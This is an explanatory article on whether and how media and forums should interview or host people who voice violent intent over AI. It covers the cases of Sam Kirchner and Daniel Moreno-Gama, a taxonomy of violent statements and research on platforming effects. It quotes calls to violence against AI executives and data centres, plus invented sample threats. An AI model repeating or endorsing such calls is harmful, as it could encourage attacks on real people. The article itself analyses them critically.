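# Interviewing and platforming people who voice violent intent about AI

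## What does it mean to give a platform to someone who talks of violence over AI?

Platforming means giving someone access to an audience through an interview, a debate, an article or a hosted account (a profile on a forum, chat server or social network that somebody else runs). Deplatforming means removing a person or group from a service or channel where they had an audience. Editors and moderators have long had to choose between the two when dealing with extremists. Since late 2025 they have also had to consider a newer kind of speaker, who believes that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or take away people's livelihoods and says that violence against its makers is justified.

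### The fears, and the people who hold them

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The worry is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of thinking, but nobody has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers intend, or to check which aims it has. A system that is more capable than its makers and pursues other aims might be impossible to stop. The heads of the companies have voiced this worry too, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* collected some of their remarks. In 2015 Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction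 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most people, though, fear more everyday harms. A majority of Americans told the pollster Pew in 2025 that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the public's general pessimism about AI mainly to automation at work and damage to human relationships.

Most people with these fears want laws and have no wish to hurt anyone. Two campaign groups with similar names recur in the cases below. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. It wants developers to stop training the most powerful general-purpose systems until they know how to build them safely, and it rules out both violence and law-breaking. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. Stop AI, based in Oakland, California, wants an outright ban on artificial general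 intelligence (AI that could match people at almost any mental task). Its members break the law, for instance by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, but it too says that it is committed to nonviolence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after a quarrel with PauseAI over law-breaking. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

### Threats and attacks so far

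The record is short, and courts have tested very little of it.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reported that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI itself had raised the alarm. According to one of its leaders, Kirchner had assaulted him during an internal dispute and the group had expelled him. Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during that dispute. No attack followed, but Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

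On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councillor who had supported a data centre (one of the large computing sites on which AI runs). Gibson's child was in the house. A note outside the door read "No Data Centers". The police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident". When CBS News covered it, they had not identified a suspect and the FBI was assisting the investigation.

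The attack on Altman's home in San Francisco followed four days later, on 10 April, and set an exterior gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. Fortune (2026) reported that authorities say he had travelled to the city intending to kill Altman, and that court documents cite his writing about "our impending extinction". Prosecutors allege that he told security guards at the headquarters that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives.

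Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. At a hearing on 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing, where the court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) recorded. His diagnosis would allow the defence to seek diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution, though his lawyer was not pursuing it then. AI podcasts have interviewed both Moreno-Gama and Kirchner. (A shooting near Altman's property soon after the fire is sometimes added to the list. OpenAI said it was unrelated.)

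Since then there have been more threats and some damage to property. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported on 19 September that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti urging people to "Burn the Data Centers". A few days later Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. In the most recent case, in November, a South Korean man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was frustrated with its answers and apparently joking, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Anthropic passed his messages and user data to the FBI, and the Korean police who went to his home found nothing dangerous, according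 to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the two April incidents do not by themselves establish a unified movement. The grievances in this list also look different: a local building project in Indianapolis, human extinction in San Francisco, and an annoying chatbot in South Korea. Terrorism researchers are still asking where this might lead. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) examined the record alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

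People also disagree about how far words are to blame. After the attack on Altman's home, the San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thought it too easy to lump campaigners for a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise treats PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern. The columnist at Platformer objected to Altman's plea to "de-escalate the rhetoric" because the companies' chiefs had supplied a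 good deal of it.

These arguments rest on very few cases. The case of one accused man who feared extinction, and whose lawyer says he was psychotic, is not evidence of how the same language affects the far larger number who heard it and stayed peaceful. "Rhetoric" is also too broad a word to be of much use to an editor, because it covers statements that have little in common.

### Five kinds of statement

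A person who talks about violence over AI may be doing any of five things. The examples here are inventions.

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Says that violence will or may happen, without approving of it | "If they go on ignoring people, somebody is going to snap." |
| Excusing | Shifts the blame away from an attacker, without calling the attack right | "I wouldn't have done it, but those companies brought it on themselves." |
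| Endorsing | Says that violence is right, or urges others to commit it | "Whoever wrecked that lab did us all a favour." |
| Threatening | Declares that they will do harm, usually so that the target hears it | "Shut it down or I'll come and shut it down for you." |
| Disclosing a plan | Tells somebody else that they intend to do harm | "I've booked the flight. After Friday he won't be building anything." |

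People who predict violence are often trying to prevent it. Lubrano warns that unheard concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. Weiss-Blatt, who disagrees with Lubrano about nearly everything else, says nobody should be surprised when talk of imminent extinction drives someone to extreme action. A programme that barred all predictions of violence would exclude them both.

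Excusing an attack is harder to identify, because explaining one can sound like forgiving it. The Platformer column argued that the companies had stoked public alarm and fought attempts to regulate them, but it also called the attacks "morally wrong" and denied that Altman's record meant he deserved one. That makes it an explanation, though without those statements many listeners would hear an excuse.

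The September graffiti is both an endorsement and a call to others. Its target was buildings, which makes it a good deal less serious (though people work in data centres) but does not change its category.

A threat does not have to be sincere. The South Korean man seems not to have meant his, but the police still came to the door because neither they nor the company could tell that from his words. Disclosing a plan is different because the speaker may not want the target to hear it. Researchers use the term leakage when a would-be attacker tells someone else about an intent to do harm. The attacker may tell a friend, or a producer before the recording starts, quietly and without anger. The categories overlap when a man tells a third person "I'm going to kill him", which is both a threat and a leaked intention.

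Interviewers can also push a guest from praising violence toward threatening it. A guest who has just praised an attack and is then asked "so would you do it yourself?" must either back down or make something close to a threat, in front of an audience.

Some of the statements that matter most fit none of the five. In December 2025 an account linked to Moreno-Gama posted "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on PauseAI's server on Discord, a group-chat service. The line is alarming when read after April, but in December, on a campaign group's server, it could have been a call to write to a senator. PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years and that none contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The question neither predicts nor endorses anything,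 so a moderator checking it against a list of forbidden statements would have found no reason to delete it.

### Live, edited, anonymous, after the fact, hosted

The same sentence carries different risks depending on how it reaches people, and chiefly on who can step in, and when.

In a live broadcast, whatever the guest says goes out immediately, including a name or a place. The host can then only argue, change the subject or end the call.

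An edited interview gives the producers time to cut a passage, add context, bring in a critic or drop the whole thing. But until it is released, they may be the only people who know what the guest said, and so the only ones who could warn others if the guest described a plan for violence.

Anonymity, through a false name or a disguised voice, denies speakers personal fame. It can also lead them to talk more freely, and it leaves listeners unable to check whether a speaker is dangerous or just bored. The programme's producers may still know who the guest is.

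Some material comes out only after an attack, such as an old recording that has become newsworthy or a conversation with the attacker in custody. The programme can no longer prevent that attack, and the material is now of interest because of it, so publication can reward the speaker in a way that was not possible before. If the speaker is awaiting trial, their words may also reach future jurors.

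A hosted account has no interviewer. The speaker decides what to post and when, moderators usually see it afterwards, and the arrangement can last for years. Moreno-Gama had such an account on PauseAI's server. Elmore stressed that the server was public, global and separate from her own organisation's channels, and that he never held an official role. This is a reasonable defence of PauseAI US, but it also shows how little a host may know about its users. His time on Stop AI's forum was shorter. The group says that it answered his question about a ban with a firm yes, and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. Nobody can tell from this whether the firm answer did any good or harm. A private exchange with a chatbot, like the one in South Korea, is not platforming, because it has no audience. It shows only that a company can receive a threat without having given anyone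 a platform.

These formats combine. An anonymous guest can appear live, and an edited interview can sit unreleased until its subject is under arrest.

### Three parties

Airtime can affect the audience, the speaker and the possible victim, and a broadcast's critics and defenders are often talking about different people. Critics usually say that the broadcast will increase the speaker's reach, the acceptance of the speaker's view, or the chance that someone acts on it. Defenders tend to say that talking will make the speaker or a listener less likely to turn to violence.

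Listeners may come to agree with the guest or recoil. They may also keep their own opinion but conclude that the guest's view is more common than they had thought, and one of them may copy an attack. An hour of serious attention might relieve the guest's sense that nobody is listening, or it might entrench a passing idea, because the guest has now defended it in public and has admirers. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more since the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". It is unclear whether an interview can do the same.

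The possible victim rarely has a say. A broadcast can expose their name to people who had never heard it, and the harm is not limited to executives who can pay for guards. Gibson said the shooting had endangered his child and disrupted the safety of the whole neighbourhood. But an interview can also protect a victim if the guest accidentally reveals something and the interviewer passes it on.

So one interview can have good and bad effects at once. Suppose 100,000 people hear a guest defend an attack, a skilful host rebuts the argument, and the audience on average becomes more hostile to violence. The guest goes home calmer, but one listener, who liked the guest and hated the host, starts looking for an executive's address. Someone who surveyed the audience or followed up with the guest would conclude that the programme had reduced the danger, even though the executive was now in more danger.

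## What happened when AI podcasts interviewed such people?

At least two AI podcasts have interviewed someone whom the police later sought or arrested over threats or violence against an AI company. Andy Mills recorded an interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama in January 2026 and published it only after Moreno-Gama's arrest in April, so until then he had information that almost nobody else had. John Sherman published an interview with Sam Kirchner in October 2024, and listeners could hear it until he deleted it thirteen months later, after Kirchner had disappeared.

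### The January interview

Mills is the editor in chief of Longview, a journalism company, and earlier helped create *The Daily*, The New York Times's news podcast. Longview makes *The Last Invention*, a series about the race to build artificial general intelligence and the people who welcome or fear it. At the start of 2026, while Mills was working on a story about political violence, his team came across the user of Stop AI's Discord server who had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He called himself Butlerian Jihad, after the holy war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

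Mills wrote in Longview's newsletter that when one of his reporters privately messaged the user to ask him to elaborate, the user replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He meant Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson and who has since gained a cult following. On the recording, which Longview released as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), Mills instead attributed the phrase to "a post". The difference matters because Stop AI's moderators could have seen a post but not a private message to Longview's reporter.

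The user was Moreno-Gama, then 19, a community college student in Texas with a part-time job. To the team's surprise, he agreed to an interview, and Mills spoke to him remotely in late January, calling him "Discord Dan". They first talked about his life. He had got an iPad at around ten, argued with strangers in YouTube comments, and moved from the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT came out while he was in high school, and at first he thought it was wonderful because it would do his homework.

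Then he found videos of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and of Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who also campaign against building it. He said he had hoped to see somebody refute Yudkowsky but never did. He talked about it so much at home that his mother suggested he join an organisation, and in 2024 he joined PauseAI. Mills asked whether he was worried about the economy, a dictatorship or human survival, and he chose survival. He argued that most people would not cross a bridge if an engineer gave it a 25 per cent chance of collapsing, and that nobody had asked the public to vote on AI. He wanted regulation, perhaps with a cap on new data centres, and plenty of peaceful campaigners would say the same.

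Mills then asked what people should be willing to do if lawmakers would not act. Moreno-Gama said they had to exhaust peaceful means, such as protesting and sharing information, before even thinking about violence. Mills asked whether violence was an option, and whether people had to stop the extinction of the human race "by whatever means necessary". After a long pause, Moreno-Gama said, "I'll say no comment."

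Mills brought up the "Luigi-ing" remark. Moreno-Gama replied that nobody should take it too literally, that people said such things all the time and that he had not meant it as a threat. He agreed when Mills suggested that he had been trying to be provocative. Mills then asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Sam Altman. Moreno-Gama said no, arguing that people like Altman had unlimited resources, that one person would not have much effect, and that the idea was not practical or worth the risk. He added that he understood the frustration of a person who might advocate it.

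He backed away from both the remark and the act, but only for practical reasons. In the edited interview that Longview published, he never says that killing Altman would be wrong. Mills asks whether it would be "wise", but not whether it would be wrong or whether the interviewee had thought of doing anything himself. The suggestion that he was being provocative also gave him an innocent explanation to accept. The full recording may contain harder questions.

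The newsletter includes an exchange that Mills left out of the episode. Asked about Mangione, Moreno-Gama said that he did not agree with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it". Mills wrote that this "stands out now in a way that it didn't then", and it does when read beside the prosecutors' account of April. In January, Moreno-Gama's reason against killing Altman was that one person could achieve little. In the document that police say they found on him, the writer urged others to kill AI executives and mentioned the need to lead by example. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he had answered his own objection by expecting others to follow him.

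The connection seems clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Mills said in the episode that Moreno-Gama was far from the only person posting such things, but that he stood out because he was willing to be interviewed. A producer who listened to the recording in February would have heard a worried young man retract a nasty joke.

Mills does not say, in the newsletter or the episode, whether anyone at Longview warned the police, OpenAI or Altman in the roughly ten weeks before the attack, or whether they discussed doing so. It is hard to judge whether they should have warned anyone, because the remark named no victim or date and the interviewee had taken it back.

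Nobody outside Longview had heard the interview before 10 April, so it cannot have inspired the attack by reaching listeners, and the case neither supports nor weakens the claim that broadcasts amplify violence. It offers a little evidence about whether being heard makes a speaker less likely to turn violent. A well-known journalist gave Moreno-Gama a long and courteous interview, and if the charges are true, that was not enough to stop him. But nobody knows what he would have done without the interview, or whether waiting for its release affected him.

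### Publishing after the arrest

When the authorities released the suspect's name, Mills realised that the suspect was "Dan". Longview published the 20-minute episode on 16 April, six days after the attack and two days after Moreno-Gama's first court appearance. *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (Mills, 2026), published in The Free Press the same day, tells the story at greater length. Mills said that, as far as he knew, his was the only recorded interview with Moreno-Gama.

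Mills's public reason for releasing the interview was the attack and the growing number of threats against people who build AI and lawmakers who vote on data centres. Listeners could hear the reasoning that led a bright teenager to say "no comment", which no court filing could have shown them. Mills also reported that PauseAI and Yudkowsky had condemned the attack and urged young people not to copy it.

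Other choices are harder to defend. The podcast's title called Moreno-Gama the attacker before he had entered a plea, although The Free Press used the word "accused" in its headline. The episode ended with an advertisement for a clothing company. Mills read lines from the alleged manifesto, including a message to Altman, and told listeners that anonymous Reddit users wanted somebody to finish what Moreno-Gama had started. In the newsletter, he quoted a post saying such attacks should happen every night. He presented these calls as a cause for concern, but a listener who sympathised with them would have learned that others did too.

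There is no published evidence of how listeners responded.

### The criminal case and the defence's account

KQED (2026) reported from the first hearing on 14 April that the state charges include two counts of attempted murder, as well as arson and attempted arson, and that Moreno-Gama could face life in prison. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. Mills put the total at 13 felony counts. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said the government might treat the case as domestic terrorism if investigators concluded that Moreno-Gama had meant to sway public policy or coerce officials. The judge, Kenneth Wine, ordered Moreno-Gama not to contact anyone named in the document or encourage others to do so.

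Diamond Ward, his public defender, disputes the charges. She told reporters that because nobody was injured, "this case is a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She said that he was autistic and had been in an acute mental health crisis, and that the authorities were exploiting his illness to win a billionaire's support. His parents called him a loving person who had recently been suffering from a mental illness. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. By July, Ward was describing his condition as acute psychosis.

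Mills, by contrast, described the person he had interviewed as "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old" and invited listeners to judge his mental state for themselves, "at least in January". Both descriptions can be true, because Ward's claim concerns April and the interviewee's parents said that the illness was recent. An edited conversation recorded ten weeks earlier is poor evidence either way, and listeners are not qualified to diagnose anybody from a podcast. The prosecution could still point to the "Luigi-ing" remark and the refusal to rule out violence, and the defence to his insistence on peaceful means.

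By early December, no reports had surfaced of a verdict or of the outcome of the preliminary hearing set for 19 August, so Moreno-Gama, who denies the charges, remains accused.

### PauseAI's moderators

Like Longview, PauseAI had dealt with him. Moreno-Gama told Mills that he had joined the group. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI replied to people who were calling him a "PauseAI activist" that he had taken part in no campaign and attended no event. Both accounts may be accurate. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers, but anybody could enter the server, and a lonely newcomer who signs up on his mother's advice may well feel that he has joined the group.

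PauseAI also said that its moderators had flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and issued a warning as a precaution. It did not identify the message. After the attack it banned him, and a moderator started to delete his messages, the usual procedure for a banned user. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages.

It was a sensible correction, and other forums could learn from it. A routine designed for spammers could have destroyed evidence in an attempted murder case. It would also have made the group look as if it had something to hide, when it was trying to show that it did not.

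PauseAI's larger defence was that no organisation can predict what everyone on a public server will do, and that the alternative to organised peaceful movements is people acting alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The first claim is true. The second is plausible, but Moreno-Gama is not a good example of it, because he had found both groups and heard from moderators in each, and neither group seems to have become close enough to him to urge restraint.

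Each of the three organisations had only part of the information. PauseAI had the ambiguous message and the December post about it being "time to actually act". Stop AI had the question about a ban. Longview had the "Luigi-ing" remark, his age, his history and about an hour of audio of him speaking. There is no public indication that any of them told the others, or had reason to think the others knew something. The combined information would still not have included a target or a plan, but it would have been more worrying than any part alone.

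### Kirchner on *For Humanity*

Kirchner and other founders of Stop AI met on PauseAI's server before they left to break the law in protest. Kirchner was already an experienced activist by the time he appeared on a podcast.

Kirchner's host was John Sherman, a journalist who had won a Peabody Award, one of American broadcasting's main prizes. Sherman became alarmed after reading about extinction risk and started *For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast* in late 2023. Kirchner's episode, "Go to Jail to Stop AI", came out on 14 October 2024 and ran for an hour and a quarter. Weiss-Blatt, the critic of apocalyptic talk, kept a copy and described it in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

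Kirchner and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had blocked the road outside OpenAI on 12 September and its entrance on 24 September, and they blocked the entrance again a week after the broadcast. The podcast advertised the episode with Kirchner's words "I'm willing to DIE for this". On the show he said that a criminal record did not matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. "What I want to do is get on the news," he said. He wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

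None of this is a call to violence. Kirchner offered to suffer for the cause, as civil disobedience requires, and wanted a court to deal with his opponents. But his premises could support violence. If executives really are in the middle of murdering everyone, most people would agree that somebody may use force to stop them. A speaker can sincerely reject that conclusion and still leave listeners, or himself, with every step of the argument except the last. Kirchner's closest colleague, Reichstadter, had come much nearer to drawing it. In September 2024, a month before the broadcast, he wrote publicly that if AGI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". An interviewer who had found this statement could have asked Kirchner about it. Weiss-Blatt does not say whether Sherman did.

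On 5 December 2024 Sherman released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 90-minute documentary made with Stop AI, which drew about 60,000 views. It also included an interview with Elmore of PauseAI US. Weiss-Blatt objected to the interview because Elmore, though she "never" advocated violence, raised the stakes about doom. Around the same time Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether the movement was creating the next Unabomber, a reference to Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against technology killed three people.

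### Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman to run its public campaigns and act as its national spokesman. By then the podcast had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers. The hiring notice itself, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, quoted his "brutal truth" about extinction: "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

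The centre soon dismissed Sherman for saying on his show that ordinary people would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the danger was. Liron Shapira, who hosts another podcast on AI risk, made the dismissal public.

People in the AI safety world argued about the decision. Sherman's defenders thought that critics had taken the remark out of context from hours of talk, that the idea was reasonable to consider given the stakes, and that the centre had sacrificed him to look respectable. They pointed out that American law treats speech as incitement only when it calls for lawless action in the near future, and that Sherman had not called for any. Others answered that legality was the wrong test, because a broadcaster also reaches people who are unwell or easily led, and some of them will read more into his words than he said.

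Sherman's remark was a prediction, but it attributed violence to understanding, while most such predictions attribute it to anger or despair. If everybody who grasped the facts would attack a lab, a listener who believes he has grasped them may conclude that attacking one is the clear-sighted response. I would not call the remark an endorsement, and Sherman evidently did not intend one, but it is closer to one than a warning that somebody is going to snap. A host can easily avoid the problem by adding that those people would be wrong to attack.

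### Kirchner's disappearance

The dismissal and most of the argument about it came before Kirchner disappeared. The account of what followed in November 2025 comes mainly from his former colleagues and has not been tested in court.

In late October, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. On Sunday 16 November, the two argued over the wording for a demonstration. Hall alleges that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Kirchner was apologetic afterwards but, as Hall recalled it, said that the time for nonviolence was over for him. Stop AI expelled Kirchner.

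According to Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, members called the San Francisco police at that point, but nothing came of it. The group stayed in touch with Kirchner until Thursday evening and did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. Early on Friday 21 November he announced online that he had left Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the blockades. Colleagues went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone inside but nobody there.

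They called the police again, alerted security staff at the large AI companies and published a warning, which Weiss-Blatt reproduced in Techdirt. Stop AI named him, described the alleged assault and said he might be "a danger to himself or others", but said it knew of no specific threat. This does not quite match the police account, in which callers reported an outright threat of murder. The callers may have known something the group did not, or people may have exaggerated a fear into a threat as they passed it on.

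OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day. It told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, though a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. Police later warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous.

Stop AI's warning won praise even from people who despise its message. An opinion piece in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argued that Kirchner and Stop AI together came very near to the conditions for making "a righteous assassin". It said all that was missing was a circle of friends willing to look the other way, and it credited the group with refusing to do so. The warning also hurt Stop AI by making its own co-founder the subject of a manhunt and giving its critics a story. Nobody knows whether Kirchner intended an attack, so nobody can say that the warning prevented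 one. It is still the clearest example in these cases of people acting on a suspicion before any attack. Stop AI had more evidence than Longview did, because its members had known Kirchner for a long time and knew of an alleged assault, his explicit rejection of nonviolence and his sudden disappearance.

### Taking the episodes down

Sherman publicly urged Kirchner, "Sam, do not do anything violent," and wrote that violence would "fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". He then deleted the October 2024 episode from Apple, Spotify and YouTube, and the documentary also disappeared.

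Deleting the interviews was understandable, because if Kirchner did attack someone, thousands of people would go looking for a recording in which he sounded brave. But the deletion came too late to affect anyone who had already listened, and the material stayed in circulation because Weiss-Blatt had kept copies of both programmes. The public now knows the conversations largely through excerpts chosen by a hostile critic, and a parent, researcher or journalist can no longer watch the full videos to find out whether Sherman challenged Kirchner. PauseAI made the better choice when it stopped deleting its suspect's messages. Sherman could have made the videos private and offered them to investigators and researchers, and perhaps he did, but the sources that record the deletion include no public explanation from him.

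Unlike the Longview interview, the broadcasts reached an audience, but no evidence links them to what followed. Kirchner had been blocking doors before Sherman interviewed him. In the thirteen months between the episode and the alleged threats, he was arrested, went to trial, lost control of the group he had founded and fell out with his friends. Any of these is a more immediate cause than the podcast. Kaufmyn and others described a man under great strain who often talked about AI killing his sister. The wish to "get on the news" suggests he valued attention, but it does not show that getting some made him more dangerous.

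There is no report of anyone acting violently after hearing Kirchner. In the published parts of his interview, Moreno-Gama credited Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy with winning him over and did not mention Sherman. That proves little, because people forget what they have watched, and researchers have not studied the show's audience. The documentary, which had 60,000 views, may have badly frightened a few viewers and persuaded others to write to a politician, but the view count doesn't show how many reacted in either way.

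Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and no later sighting has been reported. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he failed to appear in court, and the case against his co-defendants went ahead without him. Police booked Reichstadter into jail in December 2025 for allegedly ignoring an order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI says it also removed him from the group that year. Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day sentence on 14 August 2026 for her part in locking OpenAI's doors. In IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), she said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm".

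## Does an interview with an extremist win over the audience?

Nobody has published a study comparing people who heard Kirchner's or Moreno-Gama's interviews with similar people who did not, and view counts don't measure whether an interview changed minds. Researchers have made this comparison for interviews with far-right activists and people who deny scientific findings. Guests who went unchallenged moved listeners slightly towards their views. When a journalist contradicted a far-right guest, listeners kept their own opinions but still came away thinking that more people agreed with him.

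### Two Sky News interviews and a weather report

The most useful evidence comes from *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (2025), by the political scientists Diane Bolet of the University of Essex and Florian Foos of the London School of Economics. They used interviews that two Sky News channels broadcast in 2018.

In August of that year Sky News Australia interviewed Blair Cottrell, the former leader of a far-right group called the United Patriots Front, for ten minutes. He said that Australia should turn away immigrants who were "too culturally dissimilar", linked rising crime to "African gangs" and invited male viewers to join his men-only club. The interviewer challenged none of this. Within hours the channel removed the recording. It later apologised, and the interviewer resigned.

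In September Sky News UK broadcast parts of an hour-long interview with Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, an anti-Muslim street movement. Robinson wanted to pause mosque building and copy Donald Trump's travel ban, and he associated refugees with terrorism and rape. The interviewer told him that a pause would violate freedom of worship. When Robinson wrongly claimed that immigrants commit most rapes, the interviewer asked, "Where is your source for that?"

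Bolet and Foos cut the recordings into audio clips of up to two and a half minutes. They made two clips from the Robinson interview, with the same passages of Robinson speaking, but only one kept the interviewer's objections. British participants heard the challenged clip, the unchallenged clip or a weather report, chosen at random. Australians heard either Cottrell or a weather report. Participants could not skip ahead. A presenter also told them that the clip came from Sky News or from a YouTube channel, again at random. The polling firm Survation recruited 5,062 adults in Australia and 5,482 in the UK to match each country's population.

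Afterwards participants said how far they agreed with the activist's statements, which measures the persuasion effect (a change in what listeners themselves believe). They also estimated what percentage of their fellow citizens agreed, which measures perceived support, and said how respectable they found him. The table compares the people who heard an interview with those who heard the weather.

| | Cottrell, unchallenged | Robinson, unchallenged | Robinson, challenged |
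|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' own agreement | Up 3 to 4 points | Up 3 to 5 points | No change |
| Listeners' estimate of how many others agree | Up 2 to 3 points | Up 6 points | Up 2 points |
| The speaker's reputation | More people called him respectable, and more called him not respectable | Worse | Worse still |

The YouTube label made no difference in either country to what listeners believed or to how many others they thought agreed. Bolet and Foos had expected Sky News to lend the activists some authority. Their explanation is that the content matters and the channel mostly determines how many people hear it, though they concede that a sentence at the start and end of a clip is a weak reminder of its source.

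### How much is four points?

The researchers turned each person's answers into a score between 0 (rejects everything the activist said) and 1 (fully agrees with all of it), and the average score rose by about 0.04. This 4-point rise in agreement does not mean that 4 listeners in 100 changed sides.

That average could come from very different patterns among 100 listeners. Four could have gone from total rejection to total agreement, or all 100 could have moved very slightly. If each question offered five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", each step would be worth 0.25, and sixteen people could have moved up one step, say from "disagree" to "neither", while the other 84 stayed where they were.

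Bolet and Foos estimate that around 2,000 people might have shifted to the right after watching Cottrell, given a daily audience of about 50,000. That is 4 per cent of the audience, which is right only if each point on the scale stands for one person in a hundred. If 16 in every 100 viewers each moved a little, the number would be 8,000.

British listeners who heard the weather instead of an interview guessed on average that about 34 per cent of the public agreed with Robinson's statements. The average guess was about 40 per cent among those who heard the unchallenged interview and about 36 per cent among those who heard the challenged one.

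These effects are small by the usual standards of such research, and about as large as those of other political messages. Participants answered straight after listening, and the researchers then told them what was false in the clip, because it would have been wrong to leave thousands of people misinformed about Muslims and refugees. So nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted until the following week. The effect of a single clip may well fade. A weekly programme might have a more lasting effect, but the experiment can't show that.

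### Recoil, and what a challenge achieves

Bolet and Foos found no support for the common defence of platforming that people who hear an extremist for themselves will recoil. Even socially liberal listeners did not, on average, agree less with Robinson's statements after hearing him, although people who heard him were almost 60 points more likely to identify him as far right than people who heard the weather. Bolet, in the University of Essex's *Platforming right wing views helps normalise them* (2025), called the result "very sobering" for anyone who expects such views to lose credibility on air.

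The interviewer's objections removed the persuasion effect, apparently by making listeners doubt Robinson's facts. People who heard the unchallenged clip became more likely to think his statements were accurate, and the objections undid that change. But the interviewer raised a moral objection (freedom of worship) as well as factual ones, and the experiment did not test them separately.

A challenge never reduced agreement below the level in the weather group. The researchers write that challenging extreme-right ideas can "only fight them to a draw". But listeners to the challenged clip were about 9 points less likely to call Robinson respectable than listeners to the unchallenged one.

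Robinson's fame may have mattered. Many Britons already knew and disliked him, and even the friendly version of the interview hurt his reputation. Hardly anyone had an opinion of Cottrell beforehand, and the interview won him admirers as well as critics. Bolet and Foos think that airtime may backfire on notorious activists and divide opinion about unknown ones. This is a guess based on two men in two countries, but if it is right, a podcast that finds little-known guests on Discord could win them admirers.

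### Turning up to argue

Broadcasters often leave the arguing to a second guest. Critics say that putting one denier against one expert makes the evidence look evenly split. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) proposed in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* that journalists give each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it, for instance by inviting more people to speak for the scientific consensus.

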